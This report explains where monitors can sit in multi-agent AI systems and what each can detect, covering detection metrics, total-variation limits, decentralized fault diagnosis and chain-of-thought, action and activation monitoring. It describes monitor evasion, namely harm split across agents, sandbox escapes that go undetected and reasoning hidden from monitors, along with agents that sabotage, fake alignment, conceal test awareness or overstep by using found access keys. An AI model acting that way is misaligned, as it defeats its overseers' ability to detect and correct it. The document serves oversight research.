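# Where to place oversight in a multi-agent AI system, and what each layer can see

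## How agent pipelines are built and where a monitor can be attached

A multi-agent AI system divides a task among several language models, which each have their own instructions and tools and pass work to one another until they finish. Typical uses are writing software and handling customer requests. Some of the agents' actions, such as deleting files or releasing a program to the public, are hard to reverse, so the people who run these systems attach monitors, which are programs, models or human reviewers that examine evidence about the agents and raise alarms. A monitor can be placed alongside a single agent, alongside the component that directs the others, on the machines and network, or at the company that runs the model. Its position largely determines what evidence it receives and how early.

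### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

A language model on its own only produces text. It uses a tool, as Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, explains, by writing out a call with parameters, which the surrounding program then executes. That program, and not the model, holds the passwords and access keys. An agent is a language model that such a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions towards a task. (Usage varies. Weber counts any prompt-and-response component as an agent, with or without tools.)

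*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) defines the agent loop formally. At step t the agent has a history h_t, which begins with the task description. The model picks an action α_t = π(h_t), usually a tool call. The environment returns an observation o_t = E(α_t), such as the contents of a file, and the program appends the action and the observation to the history to form h_{t+1}. During a run, one agent can therefore influence another only by getting something into its history. The stored record of the run is called the agent's transcript. It contains the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts.

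An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and collects the results. A worker agent carries out one of the parts, and may delegate again. A handoff is the transfer of work, with some of its context, from one agent to another. How much context is passed varies a good deal between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex has a setting that gives a new worker either the parent's full history or only its last few turns. In Anthropic's Claude Code, each worker starts from a forked copy of the context and sends its result back as a notification. Some systems use a common protocol for the exchange. In the IT-operations system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) presents, each agent publishes a short machine-readable card of its skills, and the orchestrator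 sends out tasks and receives messages and files in return.

An edge is any path by which one agent's output can influence another, including messages, shared files and shared memory. A shared service can also become an edge. OpenAI describes training and evaluation runs in which it intended most agents to stay isolated from one another but gave agents access to a common internal server for installing software packages.

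### Chains, orchestrators, peers and shared workspaces

In a chain, each agent takes the previous agent's output as its input. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, gives the examples of MetaGPT and ChatDev, two research systems that imitate a software company with a fixed series of roles. The order is easy to follow, but *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building rules into agent systems, points out that agents in the middle may not see the user's full intent.

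In an orchestrator-worker pipeline, every assignment and every result passes through one point. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites Magentic-One, in which a single agent collects intermediate results and directs all the others. In the published case studies from one framework platform that Weber cites for 2025, the most common designs were this arrangement and a simpler variant in which a router matches each input to a predefined worker. The central point can also serve as a checkpoint. Kim and colleagues measured errors growing 4.4-fold under central coordination, compared with 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and their outputs were pooled unchecked.

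In a peer-to-peer pipeline, agents message each other directly and divide the work by negotiation, voting or bidding. No agent is in charge of the whole task, so there is no obvious place to enforce a rule. *SARC* proposes requiring agents to consult a small component that holds the rules before any action that crosses from one agent to another.

Agents in a shared workspace, or blackboard, read and write to a common store, often without addressing anyone in particular. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) built one for coding agents inside git, the version-control system most programmers use, with a signed log that agents can add to but not change. The share of work that duplicated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%. The log also preserved conflicting edits and other collisions, several of which do not appear in the history of pull requests, the finished changes that programmers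 submit for review.

Real systems mix these arrangements, and surveys classify even the famous ones differently. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* classifies MetaGPT as a chain, Yan and colleagues classify it as a shared message pool, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a security survey, classifies it as a hierarchy under a supervisor. All three labels are defensible, because a system can pass work along in a fixed order and still let every agent read a common store. The name of an arrangement will leave out some edges, so anyone placing a monitor has to list the actual ones.

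### One request through a software team

One example of a pipeline is a software team of four agents. The planner is the orchestrator, the coder writes programs, the tester runs them, and the deployer releases them with a deployment tool that copies a chosen version to either a test site or the public site. All four share a file store that keeps old versions. This team extends the planner-and-coder pipeline that *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) uses to demonstrate its recording tool.

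A user writes, "Let customers download their order history. Put the feature on the test site only, because I will release it to the public myself."

| Step | What happens | Records it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user sends the request to the planner | Session record with identifier, time, user and text |
| 2 | The planner calls the model and gets a plan | Prompt, reasoning and plan in the planner's transcript |
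| 3 | The planner hands the coding to the coder | The message as sent, in the planner's transcript, and as received, in the coder's |
| 4 | The coder reads existing code and writes new files | Tool calls and results in the coder's transcript; new versions and access entries in the file store; commands in the machine's log |
| 5 | The coder leaves the tester a note in the file store on how to run the tests | One file write and, later, one file read; no message |
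| 6 | The planner assigns the testing; the tester runs the tests and reports back | Assignment and report, each as sent and as received; the tester's transcript; test output; commands in the machine's log |
| 7 | The planner tells the deployer to release the new version | The message as sent and as received |
| 8 | The deployer calls the deployment tool and reports back | Tool call and report in the deployer's transcript; version, destination and access key in the tool's own log; a connection in the network log |
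| 9 | The planner answers the user | Final answer in the planner's transcript and the session record |

Each model call adds two more records. One is an entry at the model provider, the organisation that runs the model and answers the agents' requests. The other is a connection in the network log. The provider's entries overlap heavily because the program normally resends an agent's history with each call. The coder's transcript opens with the planner's instruction, where a user's request would be.

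Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool makes a separate record, or span, for each session, phase of work, agent step, message sent or received, tool call and model call. Its message record holds the sender, receiver, channel and identifier, but only a preview of the text and a hash that lets someone check whether two copies match. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) adds checkpoints to this list. These are saved copies of an agent's memory and environment from which an operator can restart a run.

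In their sample logs from a refund system, a single fault shows up in two agents' records. An agent that checks refund policy logs a warning that its output has a field named "reason" where the refund schema requires a "refund reason code". A third of a second later, a different agent logs an error because the payment service has rejected its request for lack of that code. Only a shared task number connects the two lines. Records like these can feed an alarm while the agents are working or help people reconstruct events afterwards. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats these two uses as separate parts of oversight, alongside the auditing of models before release.

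### The four layers

A gate is a monitor that can also block an action before it takes effect. A monitor's view is the part of the system's activity that it receives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by its view, its cadence (the points in a run at which it makes a judgement) and the function that turns the view into a suspicion score, so two monitors that run on the same model but receive different views count as different monitors.

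A layer is a place in the system where an operator can attach one.

| Layer | Raw evidence it receives | Usual owner | Block or only report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent's transcript: inputs, tool calls, tool results, and reasoning text where the provider returns it; the model's internal activity if the owner runs the model itself | The team that builds the agent | Can block: the program around the model can hold back a tool call |
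| Orchestrator | The user's request, the plan, every assignment and every returned result; workers' intermediate steps only if the workers forward them | The team that builds the pipeline | Can block: it can withhold an assignment or reject a result |
| Machine and network | Commands, file access, use of access keys, network connections, logs of shared services such as the file store and deployment tool | The infrastructure or security team | Permissions and firewalls block; many detection tools only report |
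| Model provider | Every request to its models and every response, with account and time; the model's internal activity | The company that runs the model | Can refuse a request, cut off a response or suspend an account; cannot recall a tool call it has already returned |

One product may occupy several rows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges an agent's riskier tool calls before they run, in place of human approval. Anthropic also runs the model, and a second check on its servers scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. It adds a warning but doesn't block anything. At handoffs, the classifier can refuse a delegation, but when a worker returns its results, the classifier can only attach a warning for the orchestrator.

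What a monitor can see depends partly on who owns each agent. If the software team rented its tester from another company, the team would receive the tester's messages but not its transcript. Pramod and colleagues treat such an agent as a black box, like any other outside party. An alarm's effect also depends on how the people who receive it respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, that responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

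A gate can prevent unsafe operations that a report would reveal only afterward, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They ran an agent 96 times on tasks such as order processing and planted a fault in 72 of the runs. Every change to an order left a permanent audit record. When repair began only after a run had failed, the final state was correct 99% of the time, but half of the runs had included an unsafe operation. A monitor that interrupted runs midway raised the share of safe runs from 50% to 87.5%. In the remaining runs, the agent did something irreversible before the next check.

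### Measuring detection

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, which is the lowest score that triggers an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores five of the software team's runs on a scale from 1 to 10. The two bad runs score 9 and 4, and the three good runs score 6, 3 and 1. With a threshold of 7, the monitor flags one of the two bad runs and none of the good ones, so the detection rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 4 flags both bad runs but also one of the three good ones, which raises the detection rate to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 33%.

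AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. If each bad run is paired with each good run, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the bad run has the higher score, with ties counting half. The five runs make six pairs, and the bad run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on runs in which instructions planted in a tool's output hijacked the agent. They measured an AUROC of 0.52 for monitors that judged the content of the conversation and 0.99 for monitors that judged the agent's actions.

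Even when a classifier has a good AUROC, someone has to choose its threshold, and that choice can have serious consequences. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, a quick yes-or-no filter, missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check of whatever the filter flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The test contained only 52 dangerous actions, so 17% is about nine of them, and the true rate could be well above or below that. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the full classifier would catch about eight of the ten dangerous actions in every 10,000 and wrongly stop about 40 harmless ones, so five in six alarms would be false. Bad cases are far more common in benchmarks than in real use, which is why Pramod and colleagues cap the false-alarm rate at 10% and compare detection rates under that cap.

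Neither rate depends on when the alarm came. Pramod and colleagues therefore also use a measure that counts a first flag only if it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the tool call that completes the harm. The median length of that window was two messages for hijacked agents and ten where a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A monitor that ran once every ten messages would usually run too late to flag a hijacked agent before the harm was complete.

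### Errors and concealed conduct

Operators want monitors to catch errors as well as conduct that a person or agent would rather hide. Suppose the planner leaves out the words "test site only" in step 7, and the deployer releases the download button to the public. Nobody has concealed anything, and the records are as accurate as the programs could make them, but someone still has to notice the mistake, which can be hard. Wang and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that cancels a patient's appointment before confirming a new one and then finds no free slot, while every tool call returns a success code.

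Records are less reliable as evidence when a party with something to hide may have written them. That party could be a user who splits up a request, an outsider who plants instructions in a file, or an agent with a goal of its own. The coder writes its own reasoning and reports, but a separate program records the file store's version history, so that history is independent evidence as long as the coder cannot alter it.

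Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, planted instructions, and a misaligned model pursuing its own ends. It tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples, and said it was not seeing misaligned models in practice at the time. Overeagerness doesn't fit neatly under either purpose, because an agent that finds an access key and uses it to finish the job may hide nothing and still go beyond what the user allowed.

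Detection rates for errors do not apply to conduct that an agent conceals. The monitor in Wang and colleagues' experiment flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones. But the experimenters had inserted the faults, which were wrong choices and skipped checks, and the agent had no reason to cover them up.

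## Why a monitor's view limits what it can detect

Some failures leave nothing unusual in the records a monitor receives. If the planner in the software team leaves out the words "test site only" when it passes on the user's request, the deployer's transcript looks the same as if the user had asked for a public release. A more capable monitor would do no better with that transcript alone, because the user's request appears only in the session record and the planner's transcript.

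*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves a simple form of this limit. If a good state and a bad state of a system produce the same view, a monitor that relies on that view must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. In one example, the view keeps only the shape of the graph linking the agents' work, without labels, times or identities, so two runs can look the same even though one lacks a certificate that the rules require.

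The matching pair might be very rare, so this result does not limit how often the monitor is wrong. A limit on error rates has to account for probabilities.

### The total variation bound

Suppose a view gives the monitor an observation x, which could be a single message or a whole transcript. Let P(x) be the probability of x when the activity is good and Q(x) its probability when the activity is bad. The total variation distance between P and Q adds up the differences over all the observations that are more likely when the activity is bad:

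TV(P, Q) = Σ max(Q(x) − P(x), 0)

The distance is 0 if good and bad activity produce every observation equally often, and 1 if they have no observation in common. If it is at most ε, then every monitor that uses only this view satisfies

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ε.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, give a short proof that a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. Let φ(x) be the probability that the monitor flags observation x. Its detection rate is Σ φ(x)Q(x) and its false-alarm rate is Σ φ(x)P(x), so the difference is Σ φ(x)(Q(x) − P(x)). Dropping the terms where Q(x) < P(x) cannot lower this sum, because none of them is positive. Each remaining term is at most Q(x) − P(x), because φ(x) is at most 1, and these upper bounds add up to the total variation distance.

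A monitor that flags exactly the observations with Q(x) > P(x) reaches the bound. The bound holds however the monitor arrives at φ, whether it is a keyword filter, a large language model or a human expert. With ε = 0.1, for example, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can detect at most 15% of bad cases.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) uses the bound to separate errors caused by a monitor's limited view from errors caused by its failure to use what is in that view. It considers monitors that check whether a service has leaked one customer's data while handling another customer's request. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of good cases correctly passed, cannot exceed ½ + TV/2. A monitor that scores below this ceiling has failed to use some of the signal in its view. Better training can correct that, but raising the ceiling requires a different view.

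The bound also limits AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. That curve can rise at most ε above the diagonal that random guessing gives, and it can never go above 1, so the area is at most ½ + ε − ε²/2.

### Two purchasing agents

The limit can be severe even in a simple system. Suppose a company has two purchasing agents that share a list of supplies. Exactly one agent should order each item, and each agent does so half the time. Then a fault breaks their coordination, so that either both agents order the item or neither does.

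| First agent | Second agent | Probability without the fault | Probability with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Does not order | 50% | 0% |
| Does not order | Orders | 50% | 0% |
| Orders | Orders | 0% | 50% |
| Does not order | Does not order | 0% | 50% |

A monitor that watches only the first agent sees an order half the time, with or without the fault. For this view ε = 0, so the detection rate can never exceed the false-alarm rate. The same is true of a monitor that watches only the second agent. For a monitor that sees both agents, ε = 1, and it can catch every fault with no false alarms just by counting the orders.

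A fault will often change the behavior of individual agents slightly. If it produces double orders 55% of the time and missed orders 45% of the time, each agent orders 55% of the time under the fault, compared with 50% normally, and ε for a single agent's view rises to 0.05. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the bound allows a detection rate of 10%, but the best possible monitor achieves only 5.5%. It flags one order in ten at random, so it flags 5.5% of faulty cases and 5% of normal ones. Only a monitor that flags every order reaches the bound, with 55% detection and 50% false alarms.

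Repeated observations raise the limit on detection if the fault persists. A monitor can count one agent's orders over many items and raise an alarm when the count is unusually high. If the items are independent, the best detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate are as follows:

| Items observed | Best detection rate from one agent's view |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 94% |

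By the thousandth item, the monitor has strong evidence of a fault, but the company also has a thousand doubled or missing orders. A monitor with both agents' records would have raised the alarm at the first. If the fault leaves each agent's ordering rate at exactly 50%, counting never helps, because one agent's orders look like a series of fair coin tosses with or without the fault.

What a monitor can detect also depends on how it combines its observations. Many monitors judge each step separately and raise an alarm if any step looks bad. Hu and Wang show that, over a run of K steps with a false-alarm rate of α per step, such a monitor detects at most K(α + ε) of bad runs, while its false-alarm rate can grow to Kα. When ε is small, checking more steps raises the detection rate little more than it raises the false-alarm rate. In the purchasing example, a monitor that applied the 5% rule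 to each of ten items would flag 43% of faulty series and 40% of good ones. Counting the orders in the same ten items would detect 53% of faulty series at the same 40% false-alarm rate.

### Harm that exists only in combination

Hu and Wang tested language-model agents in a similarly structured situation. Three agents each contributed a piece of text that was harmful only when combined with the others into a complete program. Hu and Wang compared several monitor views on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that comes with its own trained detector.

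| View | Clues left in the single pieces | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Yes | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| One step at a time | No | About 0.50 |
| All pieces joined end to end | No | About 0.50 |
| How the pieces relate to one another | No | 1.000 |

The first three results came from the benchmark's detector, and the last came from a fixed rule that scores whether the pieces can be grouped and ordered into one object. The detector still did fairly well when the harm was divided among several agents, as long as individual steps contained clues. Without those clues, it did no better than guessing, even with a longer stretch of text.

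An AUROC of 0.82 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. But an AUROC of 0.50 does not show that the distance is zero, because the monitor may have missed evidence in its view. In another of Hu and Wang's tests, a statistical monitor of single pieces scored between 0.475 and 0.504, while a simple check for program code in the same pieces scored 1.000. The statistical monitor did poorly even though its view contained enough evidence for perfect detection. Poor results from one monitor are therefore weak evidence that a view is too narrow.

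A monitor with a wider view can still fail if it cannot interpret what it receives. The researchers ran 50 harmful cases end to end, with each monitor's threshold set to give 5% false alarms. A monitor that received all three pieces blocked none of them. The AgentDojo detector, given the full record, blocked 10. A language model that tried to reconstruct the combined content found enough to block 6. It labeled 76% of the harmful runs suspicious, but also 34% of the harmless ones. A gate that the researchers had given the information needed to read the combined content blocked all 50. They treat it as an upper limit on what a monitor could do, since an operator would not normally have that information.

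Ordinary records can cause the same difficulty. If one purchasing agent logs product names and the other logs a supplier's item codes, a monitor with both logs cannot spot a double order until it can match the codes to the names. Access to both logs raises the upper bound on what the monitor can detect, but without that matching, what it actually detects stays well below the bound.

The measurements are narrow, covering harmful program code in three pieces and a single run. One monitor that looked for code structure in the combined text reached an AUROC of 0.956 on code but only 0.406 on harmful instructions in ordinary language. When the harmless traffic also contained real code, a monitor of this type fell to 0.090, meaning it usually ranked the harmless code as more suspicious. High scores can also come from accidents of the test set. On R-Judge, another benchmark, a classifier that used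 only the length of each run reached 0.940, then fell to chance when the researchers matched the lengths. The bound does not depend on these details, but the AUROC values should not be applied to other kinds of harm.

### Fault diagnosis with several observers

Control engineers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed, in factories, power systems and communication networks where no single point receives all the sensor readings. They model each of these as a discrete-event system, which moves between states as events occur. Each observer sees only certain kinds of event and must infer from the sequence it sees whether a fault has happened.

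*Coordinated decentralized protocols for failure diagnosis of discrete event systems* (Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 2000) describes three protocols for combining the findings of local observers through a coordinator. Under certain assumptions, these can diagnose every type of failure a single diagnoser with all the observations could. Debouk's slides, *A Discrete Event Systems Approach to Failure Diagnosis* (2000), present the protocols as a trade-off between complexity and performance. In the simplest, the coordinator does almost nothing. In another, each observer sends the set of states the system could be in, and the coordinator keeps only the states that appear in every set. The most complex adds more detailed local diagnosis and a short memory at the coordinator.

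Takai and Yamamoto (2026), in *Intersection-based architectures for decentralized diagnosis of discrete event systems*, illustrate intersecting sets with a plant that processes jobs. Each job needs a main operation and at least one of two others. Both observers see the main operation, but each sees only one of the other two. When a job gets neither, each observer must allow that the operation it cannot see took place. The coordinator intersects their sets of possible states, leaving only a faulty state. It must do this before the job leaves. Afterward, both sets contain the same normal state, because a departed job is in the same place whether or not the work was complete.

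A stricter requirement, which Qiu and Kumar (2006) named codiagnosability in *Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems*, does without a coordinator. Within a fixed number of events after any fault, at least one local observer must have seen a sequence that no fault-free run could produce. Algorithms can test a model for this property in polynomial time. The purchasing agents fail the test, because any sequence of orders and non-orders from one agent could also come from a system that works properly.

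Takai and Yamamoto give an example that is almost the reverse of the purchasing fault. A job should go through both of two operations or neither, and each of two observers sees only one operation. Neither observer can detect a fault alone, no matter how many rounds of reasoning they do about what the other would conclude. The fault is obvious to anyone who compares the two records.

### When combined records are enough

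Collecting every observer's records in one place is not always enough either. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, introduced joint observability to describe when it is. Each observer records everything it sees and sends the full record to a central point, which must decide whether the run was good or bad. The central point can do this exactly when every good run differs from every bad run in at least one observer's record.

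Separate observers can miss an ordering error even when there are only two events. In *Distributed Observation Problems* (2004), Tripakis considers a system that can produce event a and then b, or b and then a, where only the first order is correct. One observer sees a and the other sees b. Each observer's record is the same in either case, so no central analysis of the records can recover the order. The software team would have this problem if the tester's log recorded passing tests and the deployer's log recorded a release, with no shared clock or link between the entries. Nobody could tell from the two logs whether the release came after the tests.

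Comparing observations does settle other cases that no observer can settle alone. Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, describe a system in which a and b alternate in good runs, while bad runs end with extra b's. One observer sees only the a's and the other sees only the b's, so neither can tell whether a run was good. Anyone with both totals can tell by comparing them. If a were an approval by one agent and b a payment by another, an auditor would detect unapproved payments in the same way.

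Tripakis (2004) proved that joint observability is undecidable for two or more observers. No algorithm can take any finite-state model and a list of what each observer sees, and always correctly determine whether the combined records are enough to tell good runs from bad ones. With two observers, each run produces a pair of records, and the records are not enough if the same pair can come from both a good run and a bad one. Tripakis showed that an algorithm for checking this would also solve a problem about pairs of sequences that was already known to be undecidable. Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) trace the difficulty to the unlimited length of the observations.

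The result rules out a general test, but particular systems can still be analyzed, and a monitor may work well in a system that nobody has managed to check. The question is decidable when there is a single observer, when runs have a maximum length, or when any two events can always occur in either order unless one observer sees both. Tripakis and Rudie proved that their stricter condition is also decidable. It requires that, for every run, at least one observer can tell by itself whether the run was good or bad.

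These results assume that observers keep full records, and summaries can omit the detail needed for a diagnosis. In *The Diagnosis of Failures via the Combination of Distributed Observations*, Rohloff therefore has observers store their complete logs and send them in batches. Even then, the coordinator can know less than a single observer who saw all the events in order.

### What carries over to language-model agents

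This theory is most useful to an operator as a way to search for matching pairs. The operator describes a failure, then looks for an acceptable run that would leave the same records. For example, a monitor that sees only the deployer's transcript cannot distinguish a run in which the words "test site only" went missing from an acceptable run. It can if it also sees the user's request. Operators can do this search by hand for the failures that matter most, without modeling the whole system. The theory also shows when separate monitors are enough and when something has to compare their records.

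The guarantees are harder to transfer. A proof of codiagnosability depends on a complete model of what the plant can do, and nobody has one for a team of language models that write free text and run programs. Limits on run length make joint observability decidable in principle, but there are far too many possible transcripts to search. Certainty is also the wrong standard for agents whose output varies from run to run, since a healthy agent might occasionally produce almost any suspicious message. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Liu et al., 2006) extends codiagnosability to systems with probabilities, which are closer to these agents, but its approach still requires a model of the system. The total variation bound requires no model, although an operator who wants a value for ε has to estimate it from examples of good and bad runs.

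Control engineers can also usually assume that a sensor reports the same event in the same way each time, and that a broken valve does not change its behavior to avoid detection. With agents, the same message can mean different things in different tasks. An agent that conceals its conduct may also make its bad runs look more like its good ones, which would lower ε below any value the operator had measured on honest mistakes.

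## Monitoring each agent: its reasoning, actions and internal activity

A monitor attached to one agent can read the agent's chain of thought, every tool call and what led up to each call. If the monitor's owner also runs the model, the monitor can read the model's activations too, which are the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. Such monitors are already common. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a research group that tests AI models, notes that AI companies, outside organizations and governments use AI models to watch other models during training, evaluation and deployment.

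Reading an agent's reasoning is useful mainly because the agent usually writes it before a tool call, so a monitor can act before the call takes effect. Suppose the test site keeps rejecting the software team's new version, and the deployer writes in its reasoning that it will use the public site instead. A gate that reads this can hold the call before either site changes. For someone watching only the network, the first sign would be an ordinary connection to the public site, opened with a valid access key.

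### Chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads an agent's reasoning along with other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the operator can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely. They point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the model can easily retry the step.

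An agent often states an intention in its reasoning that it leaves out of its answer. Korbak and colleagues quote agents that wrote "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". One explanation is that developers reward a reasoning model for its final answer and mostly leave the reasoning ungraded, so training puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

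Another explanation is the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading models use. A Transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text. This helps a monitor only on hard tasks. On easier ones, the model may write out its reasoning from habit, and the monitor depends on that habit lasting. Even on a hard task, a model could write down the harmless steps and do the incriminating ones internally.

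An agent's reasoning can also reveal a problem even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Korbak and colleagues note that models that pretend to have goals their developers would approve of often reveal this in their chain of thought. Evidence of the pretense would not appear in any other text in the system.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor across a broad set of tests. One type of test checks for a property of the outcome, such as whether an agent with an ordinary task also completed a secret harmful one. Monitors that read the reasoning outperformed monitors that read only the actions, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. An essay, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…*, warns that researchers often have to use rules of thumb to judge whether the bad outcome occurred, and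 that their labeling errors make the estimates of monitorability less reliable.

The OpenAI study also found that using more computing power can improve monitoring. A smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it takes more computing power to run. A weak monitor improves when it spends more computation on each case, and the extra computation helps more if the monitor can read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the answers also helps.

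### Tool calls in context

An action monitor reads an agent's tool calls and outputs but not its reasoning. As a gate, it evaluates each proposed call together with the history so far. If it blocks a call, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result and can try something else. A false alarm therefore wastes one step rather than the whole run, although false alarms add up across many agents.

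A machine log lacks the history behind a command. A command that deletes a folder looks the same in the log whether the instruction came from the planner or a web page. The agent's transcript contains both the planner's message and the web page. It also preserves the order of events, so a monitor can detect that an agent read a file of passwords shortly before it opened a connection to an unfamiliar address.

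How well monitoring actions works depends on the kind of harm. Monitors that judged actions did almost perfectly on the hijacked agents that Pramod and colleagues tested, while Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues describe action-only monitoring as a minimum. It works for tasks in which a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but they do not consider it sufficient alone.

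In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence that this floor is dropping. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In one experiment, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the results for the least protected sandbox:

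| Model | Share of attempts that got out without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Models tested earlier | Under 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 45% |
| A newer model with the code name DERWENT | 32% |

The remaining 55% includes attempts that failed as well as those the monitor caught, so the 45% is not the monitor's miss rate. It also excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If refusals were equally common in this sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would attempt an escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions but did worse on simpler ones.

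Developers can also review transcripts long after a run has ended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this asynchronous monitoring separately from classifiers that block actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such review, a search for security evaluations in which a configuration error had connected Claude models to the open internet and the models had gained access to real organizations' systems. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

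Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, to Claude to read. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The first search had missed the fourth incident because it didn't cover the right transcripts, so even a flawless reader would have missed it.

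### Internal activations

The simplest tool for monitoring activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labeled good and bad examples. It produces a score, as a spam filter does. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., May 2026) reported that companies were starting to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods were not yet mature enough to make up for oversight lost elsewhere.

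Some newer methods translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that trains two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second must reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information scores poorly. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

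An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 with the tool before the model's release found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A monitor that read only the transcript would have had to guess whether the model believed this.

Another method, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It relies on an average over many positions in a text, some of which are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tested a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary results, this version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

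Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team is working on them partly because it expects a model's outputs and written reasoning to become less informative.

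Whether an operator can use any of this depends on how it obtains its agents.

| Source of the agent | Chain of thought | Tool calls with context | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team builds it on a provider's model | As much as the provider returns | All | Provider only |
| The team builds it on a downloadable model and runs the model itself | All | All | All |
| The team rents a finished agent from another company | Normally none | Only calls that reach the team's own systems | None |

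Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of their tool for several popular downloadable models, so a team in the second row can use it without training its own. A software team in the first row has to rely on the provider to read the activations from its deployment and report any alarms.

### Reasoning that models can leave out

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that developers could easily lose chain-of-thought monitoring. Much heavier training on final results might make the reasoning less readable as English. If developers grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite, the model may learn to write what graders like. New designs might let models reason at length without any text. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names commercial pressure as another risk. It also says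 that grading the reasoning might turn out to be the right approach, even if it weakens monitoring somewhat.

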